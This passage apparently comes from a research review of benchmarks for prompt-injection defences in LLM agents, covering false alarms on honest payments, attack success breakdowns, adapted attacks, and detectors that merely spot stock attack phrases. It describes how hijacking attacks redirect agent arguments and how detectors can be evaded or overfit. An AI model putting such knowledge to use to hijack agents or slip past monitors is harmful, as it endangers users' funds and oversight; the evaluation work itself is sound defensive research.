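The clean runs in *FactAuthBench* contain no attacker's text, but they do not specifically test legitimate changes to a value. Suppose Harlow really has moved to a new bank and the user has confirmed the new account. A detector that blocks every changed account would stop this payment as well as a thief's attempt. Testing honest tasks alongside attacks can expose such false alarms. Ameur and colleagues tested a simplified version of CaMeL's check, which required each value to appear word for word in the request. It blocked all 50 attacks in which the wrong value came from a trusted source, such as the company directory. But it also rejected 16 of 50 honest tasks, because the user had referred to a person or a server by a familiar name instead of typing the address.

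Results also need to be reported separately for stated, recorded and delegated values, and for each kind of argument, because the overall rate depends on the mix of cases in the test. Ameur and colleagues report that 12.0% of attacks succeeded against their own defence in their main test. All 24 successes involved message text or similar content, and none of the 134 attacks on arguments such as recipients and file paths succeeded. *FactAuthBench*'s published rates have no such breakdown.

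Leaving out tasks that explicitly delegate a value to outside content, as He and colleagues did for AttriGuard, makes a defence look better. If those tasks are included, pooling perfect forgeries with the other cases would hide differences between defences, because no detector can beat chance on a perfect forgery. How the cases are sorted also needs checking. Two annotators who reviewed 111 draft cases for *Beyond Instruction Override* agreed only 84.7% of the time on whether the request settled which source should decide and the attack contradicted it.

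Attacks adapted to a particular system usually succeed more often than fixed ones, as CAISI found in its tests. Wang, Ma and colleagues report no adapted attacks on *FactAuthBench*, so the 9.03% and 0.69% figures are for attacks that were not adapted to AuthorityFlow or CaMeL.

A detector can also pass a test by recognizing fixed wording instead of the attack itself. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) found five stock phrases in 99.6% of the AgentDojo runs where an attack had succeeded and in none of the clean runs, so a simple search for those phrases would separate the two groups almost perfectly. Detectors they trained on a different benchmark did no better than chance on AgentDojo. A sound test should therefore include attacks from a source the detector's developers did not use.

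**False alarms at realistic attack rates.** Half of the runs in *FactAuthBench* contain an attack. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of other detectors, in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. None of the evaluations varied this share. Abbasi and colleagues then calculated that if 2% of runs were attacked, one of their own detectors would raise about 12 false alarms for every correct one, even though it ranked a random attacked run above a random honest one 88% of the time. The share of alarms that were correct also depended on the honest runs used. It was 11.7% with ordinary honest runs and 3.9% with a set chosen to be difficult.

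A rough calculation for AuthorityFlow gives a similar result. On Qwen, the agent completed 130 clean tasks without a defence and 119 with AuthorityFlow. If the agent otherwise performed the same, AuthorityFlow spoiled at least 11 of 130 correct runs, or 8.5%. It prevented about 90% of the attacks that would have succeeded. At these rates, if one payment in 1,000 were corrupt, AuthorityFlow would interrupt about 94 honest payments for each theft it stopped.

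A bank would need a far lower false-alarm rate and a much larger test to confirm it. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest runs with no false alarms, roughly 20 times as many as *FactAuthBench* contains.
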